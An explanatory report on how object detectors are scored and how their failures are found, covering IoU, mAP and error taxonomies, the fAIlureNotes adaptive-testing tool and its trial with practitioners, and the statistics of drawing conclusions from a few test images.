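# Finding where object detectors fail with related categories, hard scenes and altered images

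## What object detectors do and how they fail

An object detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a category label and a confidence score. Engineers use detectors to find pedestrians in front of cars and tumours in medical scans, and to warn blind walkers of obstacles on the pavement. Developers grade detectors on large collections of labelled photographs, and a designer who chooses a ready-made one often has little information beyond that grade. The grade is a poor guide to how well the detector will work on the images in a particular job. One way to learn more is adaptive testing, in which the tester uses each result to choose the next image. Adaptive testing depends on conventions that an outsider would not guess, beginning with what counts as a correct detection.

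### Boxes, labels and scores

Given a photograph of a bus stop, a detector might return a box labelled "bus" with a confidence of 0.93, one labelled "person" at 0.88, and one around a litter bin, wrongly labelled "suitcase", at 0.31. Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Developers intend a higher score to mean that a box is more likely to be correct, but nothing in the output guarantees it. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and discards the boxes below it. A threshold of 0.25 would keep the suitcase box, while 0.35 would remove it. Thresholds vary in practice. Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026), in *ROD-Dataset*, tested six small detectors on pavement obstacles at a threshold of 0.25. Ultralytics, a company that publishes detectors of the popular YOLO family, reports in its documentation that a threshold near 0.20 best balances false alarms and misses for its model YOLO26n. Adeniji et al.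 (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, kept boxes with confidence as low as 0.10 because they wanted to study the errors.

A detector may label a litter bin "suitcase" because most detectors have a fixed label set, the list of categories their developers trained them to name. The most common label set comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 categories, 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images. COCO has suitcases but no litter bins, so a detector with that label set can only ignore the bin or give it one of the 80 names. Some newer models, called "open-vocabulary" detectors, accept a list of categories from the user instead, but they can still name only the categories on that list. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) describes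 one of them, YOLO-World.

Detectors produce their boxes in different ways. Earlier YOLO models divide the image into a grid, propose a few boxes per cell and then delete those that duplicate a higher-scoring one. Models based on a design called DETR predict the boxes as a set, and their training matches each real object to exactly one box, as *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) summarises. A tester who has only the final list of boxes can mostly ignore the difference.

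### When a detection counts as correct

People draw the reference boxes by hand or check them, and a program compares the detector's boxes with these. The measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and the union is 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, the IoU falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43. The usual threshold for a correct detection is 0.5, which a box of the right size reaches when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

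*Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (Borji, 2020) describes how predicted boxes are matched to real objects. For each category, the program goes through the boxes from highest to lowest confidence. A box is correct if its IoU with a real object of that category reaches the threshold and no earlier box has been matched to that object. Otherwise it is a false detection. Real objects left unmatched are missed detections.

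A detector's score depends a good deal on the overlap (IoU) required for a box to count as correct. Zandi and colleagues trained a small detector only on manholes, and it scored 0.995 at an IoU of 0.5 but 0.648 when they averaged over stricter thresholds up to 0.95. The edges of a manhole are hard to place because it is a dull circle on a rough grey road. A loose box is good enough for a walker about to step on the manhole, but a robot that has to grip an object needs a tight one.

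### Average precision and what it hides

The standard metric is mean average precision, or mAP. For each category, the program pools the boxes from all test images and sorts them by confidence. At each point down the list, it computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the category's average precision (AP), and mAP is the mean AP over all categories. COCO's version also averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The calculation needs a confidence score for every box, so it cannot be applied directly to general vision-language models that return boxes without scores, a problem that *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) had to work around.

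On this scale, the largest model in *GTR* (2026), a paper on fast detectors, scores 59.4 out of 100 on COCO. This score is not the percentage of objects it finds, because a model can find nearly every object and still lose points for loose boxes or confident false alarms.

A detector can fail completely on one of 80 categories with little effect on its average. If one category's AP drops from 60 to zero, the mean falls by 0.75 points. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) reports that a YOLO detector of that time had an AP of about 5 out of 100 on hair driers and oranges, and 4 on knives. Recent detectors are still uneven. The six that Zandi and colleagues tested in 2026 had mean recalls between 0.87 and 0.89, but none exceeded 0.68 on dustbins. The same researchers warn that a model could miss every fire hydrant and still have a strong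 overall recall. Their overall figure is a plain mean over 25 categories, so that failure would lower it by four points.

Failures within a category are harder to notice because the results table has no row for them. Suppose 3 in every 100 bicycles in a test set are lying on the ground and the detector misses all of them. The AP for bicycles falls by about 3 points and the mAP over 80 categories by about 0.04. Fallen bicycles would then be a failure group, a set of images that share a describable feature and on which the detector fails unusually often. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the usual formal definition, which requires the average error inside the group to exceed the overall average by more than a chosen margin. To build a catalogue of such groups, they pooled the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model on about 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers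 wrote 21 descriptions for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The groups include red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs and faces that are not upright. This method takes a lot of labour and can only find groups that appear in the 12,000 images.

### Kinds of error

A detector can miss an object, give it the wrong label, put the box in the wrong place, or draw a box on nothing. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) turned these errors into a scheme that many later studies use. It adds duplicate detections and detections with both the wrong label and a misplaced box, and it separates the error types using thresholds on intersection over union (IoU).

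| Error | Best IoU with a real object | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 0.5 or more | Wrong |
| Misplaced box | 0.1 to 0.5 | Right |
| Wrong label and misplaced | 0.1 to 0.5 | Wrong |
| Duplicate | 0.5 or more | Right, but a higher-scoring box already has the object |
| Box on nothing | Below 0.1 | Any |
| Missed object | No box that the wrong-label or misplaced rows already cover | None |

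The scheme counts a dog labelled "cat" as one wrong label rather than as both a false cat and a missing dog. To measure how much each type of error matters, Bolya and colleagues correct every error of that type, leave the others unchanged and see how much mAP rises. They start from the original output each time. An earlier COCO tool kept its previous corrections as it moved from one type to the next, which made the types it corrected late look worse than they were.

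Errors that lower mAP equally can differ in how much they matter. In a warning system for pedestrians, a false alarm causes a needless buzz, while a miss can lead to a collision. Zandi and colleagues therefore rank their detectors by recall. The detector that misses the fewest obstacles comes first by this measure but only third by mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

Sorting errors by cause goes back to 2012, when Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai analysed two leading detectors in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of roughly 10,000 photographs with 20 categories. They split false detections into misplaced or duplicate boxes, confusion with a similar category (a cat for a dog, a bus for a car), confusion with some other labelled object, and confusion with the background. Background mattered less than one might expect. Among one detector's most confident false detections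 of animals, 63 per cent were confusions with other animals and 9 per cent were confusions with background.

To study misses, they labelled how much of each object was hidden, which parts and sides were visible, and how large it was. AP depends on how many objects a group contains, so they replaced that number with a constant before comparing groups. Size was the best single predictor of whether a detector would find an object, but it explained only about a fifth of the uncertainty. The detectors missed nearly all objects in the smallest tenth of each category.

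One detector that Hoiem and colleagues examined scored 0.49 on aeroplanes in full view and 0.00 on heavily hidden ones, but its overall score was still 0.44 because few aeroplanes in the photographs were heavily hidden. Across the categories they examined, making hidden objects as easy to detect as visible ones would have raised the overall score by 0.05 at most. They worried that real progress on such cases would look worthless. The detectors and their scores are long obsolete, but the worry applies to any score that averages over a test set. Bolya and colleagues later merged confusions between similar categories with confusions between dissimilar ones, because separating them requires a hand-made list of which categories resemble each other. The older split is more useful for testing whether a detector can tell similar categories apart.

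### Where competence ends

A competence boundary separates, along a stated dimension, the inputs a detector handles correctly from those it does not. Three dimensions cover most of what testers try.

A detector can fail because of an object's category. The object may be outside the label set, which makes it an out-of-distribution category, or it may be in the set but resemble another category there. COCO's only road sign label is "stop sign", so a detector trained on it could easily mistake the red signs in Zhang and colleagues' catalogue for stop signs. The detectors in *PMMA* (2026) had separate labels for people with canes and people with no mobility aid, but often confused the two because the cane is thin.

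Detectors can miss familiar objects in hard scenes. In tests of pedestrian detectors, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that misses rose most when something hid the lower body. A typical case is a person standing behind a parked car. The miss rate averaged about 21 percentage points higher when the hips, knees or ankles were hidden, compared with 5 points higher for the eyes, ears and nose.

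*Image condition.* In these failures, the scene stays the same but the image is darker, blurred or rotated. Borji found that detectors failed on blurred and upside-down images that people seem able to interpret with some effort.

The word "boundary" fits image condition best, because a property like brightness has a scale, and a tester can darken a photograph in steps until the detector no longer returns a box. Categories have no such order, so their boundary is closer to a list of which ones the detector handles and which it doesn't. Both kinds of boundary depend on the confidence threshold and the IoU threshold, so they are hard to interpret when those settings aren't reported.

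### Unknown unknowns

In *Beat the Machine*, a 2011 paper on finding errors in web-page classifiers, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost separated a model's low-confidence errors, or known unknowns, from its high-confidence errors, or unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues gave an exact definition in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). A case is an unknown unknown if the model's score for its predicted label exceeds a set threshold and the true label is different. In their example, all the dogs in the training images are black and all the cats are white or brown, so the model learns to classify by colour and labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

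"Unknown unknown" can also mean something a person has not thought of. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023), written by an economist, uses the term for contingencies that nobody had described in advance. An error can fit one meaning without the other. A tester may fully expect a detector to label a toy car "car" with a confidence of 0.95, but may be astonished by a wrong label at 0.30. Attenberg and colleagues shift between the two meanings, asking at one point about kinds of hate speech that a model's builders never considered. Below, "unknown unknown" means a confident error, as in *fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023), and "unanticipated error" means one the tester had not thought of. When an error is both, neither the detector's confidence nor the tester's expectations give any warning of it.

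The definition of a confident error comes from classifiers, which return a label for every input. It fits missed objects badly because a detector can return nothing for an object. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates the chance that a given box is wrong, so it has to leave out missed objects, which have no box. A complete miss therefore gives as little warning as a confident mistake, and it seems sensible to count the two together.

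Lakkaraju and colleagues also state the assumption that errors from gaps in the training data tend to cluster, as the white dogs do, and that the available features can describe the cluster. Any guided search depends on this assumption. If errors fell at random, finding one would not help find the next, and a guided search would do no better than an unguided one.

In most machine-learning research, an "adversarial" image is one that a program has altered, often by adding a faint optimised pattern, to make a model fail. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, argue that untouched photographs that people read easily but models get confidently wrong are a better guide to failures in daily use than these manipulated images. In this report, an "adversarial variation" is also an ordinary one, such as dimmer light, some blur or a tilted camera, which the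 tester picks because the detector will probably fail on it.

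## A tool that suggests the next image to test

fAIlureNotes is a web tool for designers who want to build an application around a ready-made object detector and need to know where the detector fails. The user picks an image, draws the boxes that a correct detector ought to return, and runs the detector. The tool then lists the differences and can propose what to try next. Moore and colleagues built it after interviewing ten practitioners, and tried it out with ten others. It makes a good worked example of adaptive testing because their paper describes the whole loop, down to the equations.

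### The interviews

The ten interviewees were user researchers, product designers and product managers, with an average of 5.2 years' experience with AI products. Most of their methods for anticipating failures did not involve the AI model. They acted out scenes, sketched the journeys of imaginary users, or had a colleague pretend to be the AI behind a mock-up. One read science fiction for ideas. Several released a first version quickly and learned about its failures from users' feedback and error logs.

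For the last 20 to 30 minutes of each interview, the researchers had participants test a real detector for an imagined app that teaches single words of a foreign language. A learner would photograph a scene, the detector would find the objects, and the app would supply the words. The detector was DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) presented in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* and trained on COCO. Participants used it through Hugging Face's *DETR (End-to-End Object Detection) model with ResNet-50 backbone*, a web page with documentation and a panel for uploading images. The researchers encouraged them to find realistic images that would "break" the model. Participants looked for pictures on Google and tested between three and ten each.

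One user researcher imagined a tourist in a French café and tried a picture of a croissant, which DETR labelled "cat". Moore and colleagues attribute the error to the label set, which has no croissant. That explains why DETR couldn't give the right label, but not why it gave "cat" rather than "donut", which is in COCO, or no label. Another participant found that DETR labelled planets as balls in a picture of the solar system.

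A product manager had heard that vision models do badly on people of colour. DETR missed a dark-skinned person in the top row of his picture, so he tried someone with many facial tattoos, and DETR missed that person too. This is adaptive testing by hand, but it is weak evidence that skin colour or tattoos caused the misses, since a person in the top row might also be small or partly hidden.

A designer who wanted the app to teach plurals tried one apple, then several, and was disappointed. The word "apples" is not among the detector's possible outputs, and a detector that draws a correct box around every apple has done everything its developers trained it to do. Designers still count this as a failure because it would let down the learner. Moore and colleagues wanted a tool that covered such cases and helped explain them, started from particular users and settings, and made it easy to test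 a slightly altered guess.

### Matching expected boxes to detected ones

The paper demonstrates the tool with Eva, a fictional designer working on the same language app. Eva invents a user called Tom, a tourist in Berlin, and a scenario in which he is on a guided walking tour. She has no photograph for the scenario, so she types "Taxi in Berlin", and the tool shows her two images, one generated by the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and one from a Google search. Eva picks one, draws a box around the taxi and labels it "taxi". She runs DETR only after labelling the image, and it returns two boxes labelled "car", one on the taxi and one on a vehicle in the background.

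Eva can see which of the two boxes belongs to her taxi, but the program needs a rule. It uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing the members of two sets at the lowest total cost. The cost of pairing an expected object, with label $c$ and box $b$, and a detected one, with label $\hat{c}$ and box $\hat{b}$, is

$$L_{\text{match}} = 0.5\,L_{\text{class}}(c,\hat{c}) + 0.5\,L_{\text{box}}(b,\hat{b})$$

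The label cost $L_{\text{class}}$ is 0 if the two labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The box cost has two parts of its own:

$$L_{\text{box}} = 0.5\,\lVert b-\hat{b}\rVert_1 + 0.5\,L_{\text{GIoU}}$$

The first part adds up the absolute differences between the coordinates of the two boxes. The second is the generalised IoU loss. Ordinary IoU is zero for any two boxes that don't overlap, whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the image. The generalised version adds a penalty for the empty space around them. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula, in which $C$ is the smallest box that encloses both:

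$$L_{\text{GIoU}} = 1 - \mathrm{IoU} + \frac{\text{area of } C \text{ outside both boxes}}{\text{area of } C}$$

All four weights are 0.5, but two of them apply within the box cost, which is itself weighted by 0.5. A label mismatch therefore has a weight of 0.5, and the two box measures have 0.25 each.

Some invented coordinates, running from 0 to 1 across and down the image, show how this works for the taxi. Eva's box extends from 0.20 to 0.70 across and from 0.40 to 0.80 down. DETR's box on the taxi is the same size but 0.05 farther to the right. DETR also draws a small box on the background car, from 0.80 to 0.90 across and from 0.40 to 0.50 down.

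| Cost of pairing with Eva's "taxi" | Box on the taxi | Box on the background car |
|---|---|---|
| Label mismatch | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate difference | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Generalised IoU loss | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| Weighted total | 0.57 | 1.09 |

Both labels differ from "taxi", so the positions decide, and the algorithm pairs Eva's taxi with the right box.

The method can also match a box to the wrong object. Suppose Eva had written "car", and DETR had labelled the taxi "truck" and the background vehicle "car". The background box would no longer have a label cost, so its total would drop to 0.59, just above the 0.57 for the box on the taxi. If the background car were 0.05 closer, its total would be 0.55, and the tool would pair Eva's box with the wrong vehicle and report a correct detection.

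Moore and colleagues adapted this cost from the one that Carion and colleagues use to train DETR. The original uses the probability that the detector assigns to the right label, so a box that almost received that label has a lower matching cost. fAIlureNotes compares only the final labels, so "car" and "toaster" add the same cost when the user expected "taxi". The original also measures positions as fractions of the image. The fAIlureNotes paper gives no units, but the tool presumably does the same, because differences in pixels would run into the hundreds and make the label cost irrelevant.

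### Error tags and warnings

Once the algorithm has paired the boxes, simple rules assign the tags. A pair with the same label is a correct detection, and a pair with different labels is a false detection. An expected object without a partner is a missing detection, and a detected object without a partner is an "unnecessary" one. The rules tag Eva's taxi as a false detection and the background car as unnecessary. She rates how serious each would be for Tom from 1 to 7, giving the taxi a 5 and the background car a 1.

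These tags are cruder than the error types in the previous section. For the pairing, the paper cites SciPy's *linear_sum_assignment*, which pairs every object in the smaller of the two sets, so only the larger set can have objects left over. A single image can therefore have missing detections or unnecessary ones but never both, unless the tool also rejects pairs that match too poorly, and the paper mentions no such limit. If a user draws a box around a croissant on the left and DETR returns only a chair on the right, these rules treat the croissant as mistaken for a chair, although most people would call that one missed object and one extra box.

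The tool doesn't require a minimum overlap to count a detection as correct. If a box is loose, it only shows a warning, when the IoU of a pair is below 0.7. It also warns when the confidence is below 0.95 or when the detector returns nothing. The 0.7 and 0.95 limits are strict by the usual standards.

A separate tag shows whether each expected label is in the detector's label set. Eva learns from it that DETR has no taxi category, so no taxi photograph could have produced the answer she wanted. The check requires a list of the detector's categories, which users are expected to provide when they add a model.

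The user's choice of words can affect both the tag and the verdict. In an example from the paper's appendix, the user expects a "man", a backpack and a bicycle, and the detector returns two people, a backpack and a bicycle. The algorithm correctly pairs the man with the person on the bicycle, but the rules count this as a false detection because the labels "man" and "person" differ. The paper doesn't describe any way of handling synonyms. If someone writes "sofa", the tool might report that DETR doesn't recognise sofas, although DETR detects them as "couch". The experiments with neighbouring categories, described below, address the harder question of whether "car" is a wrong answer for a taxi.

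### Three rules for the next image

After each test, the tool can suggest a short text prompt for the next image. The prompt depends on what happened to the object.

| Rule | When it applies | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | The expected label is outside the label set | A broader or narrower category that is inside it |
| Challenge | The detector found the object and labelled it correctly | The same kind of object in conditions that vision models often handle badly |
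| Repeat | The label was wrong, although the right one is in the set | A similar object |

Eva's taxi image triggers Guide. The tool queries the Words API, an online dictionary service. API Evangelist's *Words API Hierarchy API* lists its look-ups, which include "typeOf" for broader terms and "hasTypes" for narrower ones. A taxi is a type of car, and COCO has cars, so the tool suggests a picture of a car. If DETR labels it correctly, Eva has some reason to think the problem with the taxi was vocabulary. She already had a strong hint of this, because DETR had just labelled the taxi "car".

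Guide would be less useful for the croissant, because COCO has no category for the broader terms "roll" and "bread". A person might try a doughnut, which has a similar colour and appears in the same cafés. The rule can't suggest this because it relies on the meanings of words, while detectors confuse things that look alike or appear in similar places.

If DETR finds the car that Guide suggested, Challenge suggests harder images of a car. The paper's examples for a correctly detected cat are "An image of a cat at night" and "Many cats", because vision models tend to do worse on dark or cluttered images. Eva might therefore get a car at night or a crowded car park. These prompts are based on general experience of vision models, so they would be the same for a detector that works well in the dark.

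Suppose DETR then labels the car at night "boat". Since "car" is in the label set, Repeat applies. The tool cuts the car out of the image and passes it to a captioning model, whose description becomes the next prompt. If DETR also fails on the new image, Eva may have found a failure group, while a success would suggest that something particular to the first image caused the error. This step depends on a good caption, but an image that is hard for a detector may also be hard for a captioning model, and a bad caption would lead Eva to test something else.

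As the paper describes them, the rules don't cover objects that the detector misses even though their labels are in the label set. If DETR misses a pedestrian, Eva gets no suggestion. This is a serious gap because a miss gives little warning. The rules don't cover unnecessary detections either. They use only the latest tag and the label set, not the confidence score or what the user learned from earlier images.

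Separately, the tool can make copies of an image with different brightness, rotation or blur at the press of a button. (The paper mentions four kinds of variation but names only these three.) These variations make it easier to tell what caused a failure than new images do. When Eva tests a generated picture of a car at night, the car, the street and the camera angle may all have changed along with the light. If she darkens the picture she already has, only the light changes. A later section covers experiments on how much such changes harm detectors.

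After the tests, the tool counts correct, false, missing and unnecessary detections for each imaginary user, so Eva can see whether Tom would get worse results than a student on a semester abroad. She can also run other detectors and compare them. The tool puts each failure on a card, and Eva sorts the cards into groups on a canvas. She names one group "Model fails on rotated images" and suggests as a remedy that the app detect tilted photographs and ask the learner to retake them.

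### The trial with ten practitioners

Eight designers and two product managers took part in the trial, and seven of the ten had worked on AI products before. Each used both fAIlureNotes and the Hugging Face page during a 60-minute video call, in random order. The detector (DETR) and the task (the language app) were the same for both. Participants received a user profile and three sample images, and could add their own images. They also received a detailed walkthrough of fAIlureNotes, but the paper mentions none for the Hugging Face page.

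The comparison page is easy to improve on. In a 2024 copy, the text under "Intended uses & limitations" gives object detection as a use and explains where to find other versions of the model, but includes no limitations. The page gives an average precision of 42.0 and identifies COCO as the training data, but doesn't list the 80 categories.

| | fAIlureNotes | Hugging Face page |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per image | 5 min 59 s | 5 min 2 s |
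| Share of time spent outside the tool | 1% | 24% |
| Participants who made image variations | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10, with their own software |
| Participants who wrote down design ideas | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Drawing boxes and reading the tags took up at least part of the extra minute per image. People had an hour to try both tools and spent about six minutes on each image, so nobody can have tested more than a handful of images with either tool.

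With fAIlureNotes, participants produced an average of 1.6 failure groups and 1.4 remedies. Moore and colleagues conclude that their tool "significantly outperformed" the page in the quality of assessments and design ideas, though they report no statistical test. Participants wrote down far more ideas with fAIlureNotes, but it has a canvas for recording them and the page has nowhere to save anything. Five participants described patterns aloud while using the page, including one who noticed that DETR seemed to detect only objects in the foreground. Moore and colleagues nevertheless write, in discussing limitations, that nobody found failure patterns with the page. The trial is good evidence that a canvas helps designers record failures, but much weaker evidence that they found more of them.

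There is even less evidence about the suggestions. Participants generated images about three times per session, but mostly from their own prompts. Only one person used the suggested prompts, and only once. The study did not include a version of the tool without suggestions, so their effect would have been unclear even if people had used them often. The paper doesn't explain why people rarely used them. Perhaps participants still had ideas of their own after so few images, and there were no suggestions for some of the errors they saw.

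Four of the ten participants used the variations, making them the more popular kind of help. Two people made variations in separate software during the other half of the session, so designers seem to find the idea natural. The paper doesn't report how many failures the variations exposed.

### What the participants found

Of the results that fAIlureNotes tagged, 56.4 per cent were unnecessary detections, 24.5 per cent were missing ones and 8.2 per cent were false ones. Participants had also drawn boxes around the objects they expected, and 66.7 per cent of these were outside DETR's label set.

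An unnecessary detection is any detected object that the user didn't draw, so it is often not a mistake by the detector. The car behind Eva's taxi, for example, really was a car. Carion and colleagues report an average of seven labelled objects per COCO image. If a user drew one box on an image with seven such objects, a perfect detector would produce six unnecessary detections. Two participants found the extra boxes a nuisance, and one imagined letting learners delete them with a click. That is useful for a designer of the app to know, but the 56.4 per cent mainly reflects how few boxes people drew.

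The three shares add up to 89.1 per cent, and the paper doesn't explain the rest, which could be correct detections. Counts of 62 unnecessary, 27 missing, 9 false and 12 correct detections, 110 in total, would give all three published percentages. Participants would then have drawn 48 objects, and the reported 66.7 per cent would be 32 of them. These counts are a reconstruction, and others might fit too. If these counts are right, DETR failed on 36 of the 48 objects, but it had no label for 32 of those and so was certain to fail on them. It would have had a label for the object in only four of its failures.

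Anyone with a printed list of the 80 categories could have predicted the other 32. The tag that reports them is still useful, because designers evidently don't know the list. While using the Hugging Face page, one participant had wondered whether reflections on a cooking pot were causing DETR to fail. He said afterwards that fAIlureNotes would probably have shown him at once that the pot was outside the label set, and saved him a search for less shiny pots. Five participants made a failure group for objects outside the label set, and three made one for labels that were too general, such as "person" for a dancer. Both groups describe limits of the label set and reveal little about where DETR stops recognising objects it has labels for.

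The paper also presents variations as a way to explore unknown unknowns. In the trial, 73.2 per cent of the warnings were for confidence below 0.95, but the paper doesn't report how many wrong labels had high confidence, although the tool has the scores. Unanticipated errors are harder to count, because Eva's box records what the detector should return, which may differ from what she expects it to return. A designer who expects DETR to fail on a taxi draws the same box as one who is surprised by the failure. To distinguish the two, the tool would have to prompt users for a prediction before each run.

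Participants liked the tool, rating it 5.91 on a seven-point scale for being supportive and 5.00 for efficiency, but they gave it only 4.40 for clarity. Those with little experience of object detection struggled with the failure types. The paper reports no ratings for the page. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was small, short and conducted outside real projects, and that no AI engineers checked the failure groups.

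### Later tools

Nobody appears to have published an extension of fAIlureNotes or a controlled test of its three rules. The most similar systems include AdaVision, discussed below with the studies of human testers, and *VISLIX* (2025), which uses language models and vision-language models to find and describe groups of images, mainly for object detectors. Experts can explore these groups and test others where they suspect failures. VISLIX needs a collection of images to search for groups, whereas a fAIlureNotes user can start from a typed phrase, before anyone has collected data for the product.

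## What a few test images can and cannot show

Participants in the fAIlureNotes trial had time for only a handful of images each. The conclusions a tester can draw from so few images depend on both their number and how the tester chose them. The calculation is simplest when the tester picks images at random and the detector passes on all of them.

### When every image passes

Suppose Eva's app is already running and she draws *n* photographs at random from those that learners upload. She decides beforehand what counts as a pass, for instance that the detector finds every object at an IoU of 0.5 and draws no false boxes. If the detector fails on a share *p* of all uploads, the chance that it passes on all *n* images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

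$$p_{\text{max}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Images, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A run of test images with no failures puts an upper bound on the detector's failure rate. If the true rate were above that bound, the chance of such a run would have been less than 5 per cent. Three images without a failure rule out very little, because a detector that fails on half of all uploads still has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three.

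An upper bound of 10 per cent on the failure rate requires 29 trials without a failure, a bound of 1 per cent requires 299 and a bound of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995, according to *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy. Medical researchers use the shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the sample size, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. For ten images, the shortcut gives a bound of 30 per cent, while the exact bound is 26 per cent. One failure among the ten would raise the exact bound to 39 per cent.

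Small samples are just as weak for comparing two guesses about a detector's failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for tests of harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass-or-fail test. Suppose Eva wants to know whether her detector fails on 1 per cent of uploads or 0.5 per cent. Ten images without a failure would multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by only 1.05. Doubling the odds takes 138 such images, and multiplying them by ten takes 458.

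All these figures are valid only if the images come from real use and are independent of one another. Ten frames from one video don't count as ten images, because a detector that misses a parked van in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The tester also has to notice failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If Eva drew only one box on an image, that image can't show that the detector missed three other objects.

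### Why suggested images give a different answer

The suggestions in fAIlureNotes break both assumptions. Challenge proposes the kinds of images that detectors often fail on, and Repeat proposes images that resemble one the detector has just failed on. These images should expose failures faster, but the share the detector fails on is not an estimate of how often it fails in use.

Suppose that cars at night make up 1 per cent of uploads and that the detector fails on 40 per cent of them. They add 0.01 × 0.40, or 0.4 percentage points, to the overall failure rate. If the detector fails on 2 per cent of everything else, the overall rate is about 2.4 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses the same sum to divide a model's accuracy between conditions with plenty of data and conditions with little. Eva would need, on average, 250 random uploads to find one failure on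 a car at night, but only two or three pictures if she asked for cars at night.

Now suppose she tests ten random uploads and ten cars at night. She should expect about four failures in 20 images, or 21 per cent, which is roughly nine times the true rate. She could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of uploads, but a designer testing before launch has no uploads to count. Night-time cars would add 0.04 percentage points to the overall failure rate if they made up 0.1 per cent of uploads, and 2 points if they made up 5 per cent. Even the 40 per cent failure rate for these cars applies only if her test pictures resemble the ones learners will take, which is doubtful for generated images.

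Targeted images are better suited to a narrower question, such as whether the detector copes with darkness. Suppose a detector that copes with darkness fails on 10 per cent of dark pictures, and one that doesn't fails on 90 per cent. A single pass is then nine times as likely with the first detector as with the second. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary tests to get equally strong evidence on whether a detector fails in 0.1 or 0.05 per cent of cases. However, if the pictures are so dark that both detectors fail on 90 per cent of them, neither a pass nor a failure helps to tell the detectors apart. Testers should therefore avoid the most extreme adversarial variations, even though these produce the most failures.

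### Kinds of failure that have not appeared yet

Even a random sample can miss whole kinds of failure. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen so far:

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Ecologists use it in surveys of species, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to software testing. An invented sample of 100 random uploads shows how it would work for a detector:

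| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Correct | 88 |
| Missed a distant person | 6 |
| Labelled a van "truck" | 3 |
| Missed a bicycle behind railings | 1 |
| Labelled a statue "person" | 1 |
| Drew a box on a reflection | 1 |

Three kinds of failure appeared only once each in the 100 images, so the next upload has an estimated 3 per cent chance of showing a new kind. Since the detector failed on 12 of the images, about a quarter of future failures would be of kinds missing from this table.

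The formula works because the share of reports whose kind was seen only once is close, on average, to the chance that the next report is of a new kind. A kind with probability *p* is expected to contribute $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ to $f_1/n$ and $p(1-p)^n$ to the true chance of a new kind, and these are almost the same when *p* is small. The estimate is slightly too high on average, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, recommend it to software developers as a cautious figure for deciding on a release. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3 per cent against a true value of 27.7. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 per cent of the samples, so it is not a reliable upper bound for a small sample. If Eva tests three images and all pass, no kind of failure has appeared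 and the estimate is zero, although the bound on her failure rate is still 63 per cent.

One photograph can contain several errors. Software testers face the same problem, because one run of a program exercises many parts of its code. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in which the usual formula produces a "probability" of 23 after one run. They instead count the runs that contain at least one item seen only once, not the items themselves. If the statue and the reflection in the table had been in the same photograph, Eva would count two images instead of three kinds, and the estimate would be 2 per cent.

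The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. If Eva split "missed a distant person" into people sitting, walking and cycling, she would probably have more kinds that appeared only once, and so a higher estimate. Pal and colleagues saw a similar effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and movement intensity, they got 78 conditions, and a larger share of use fell in conditions with little data.

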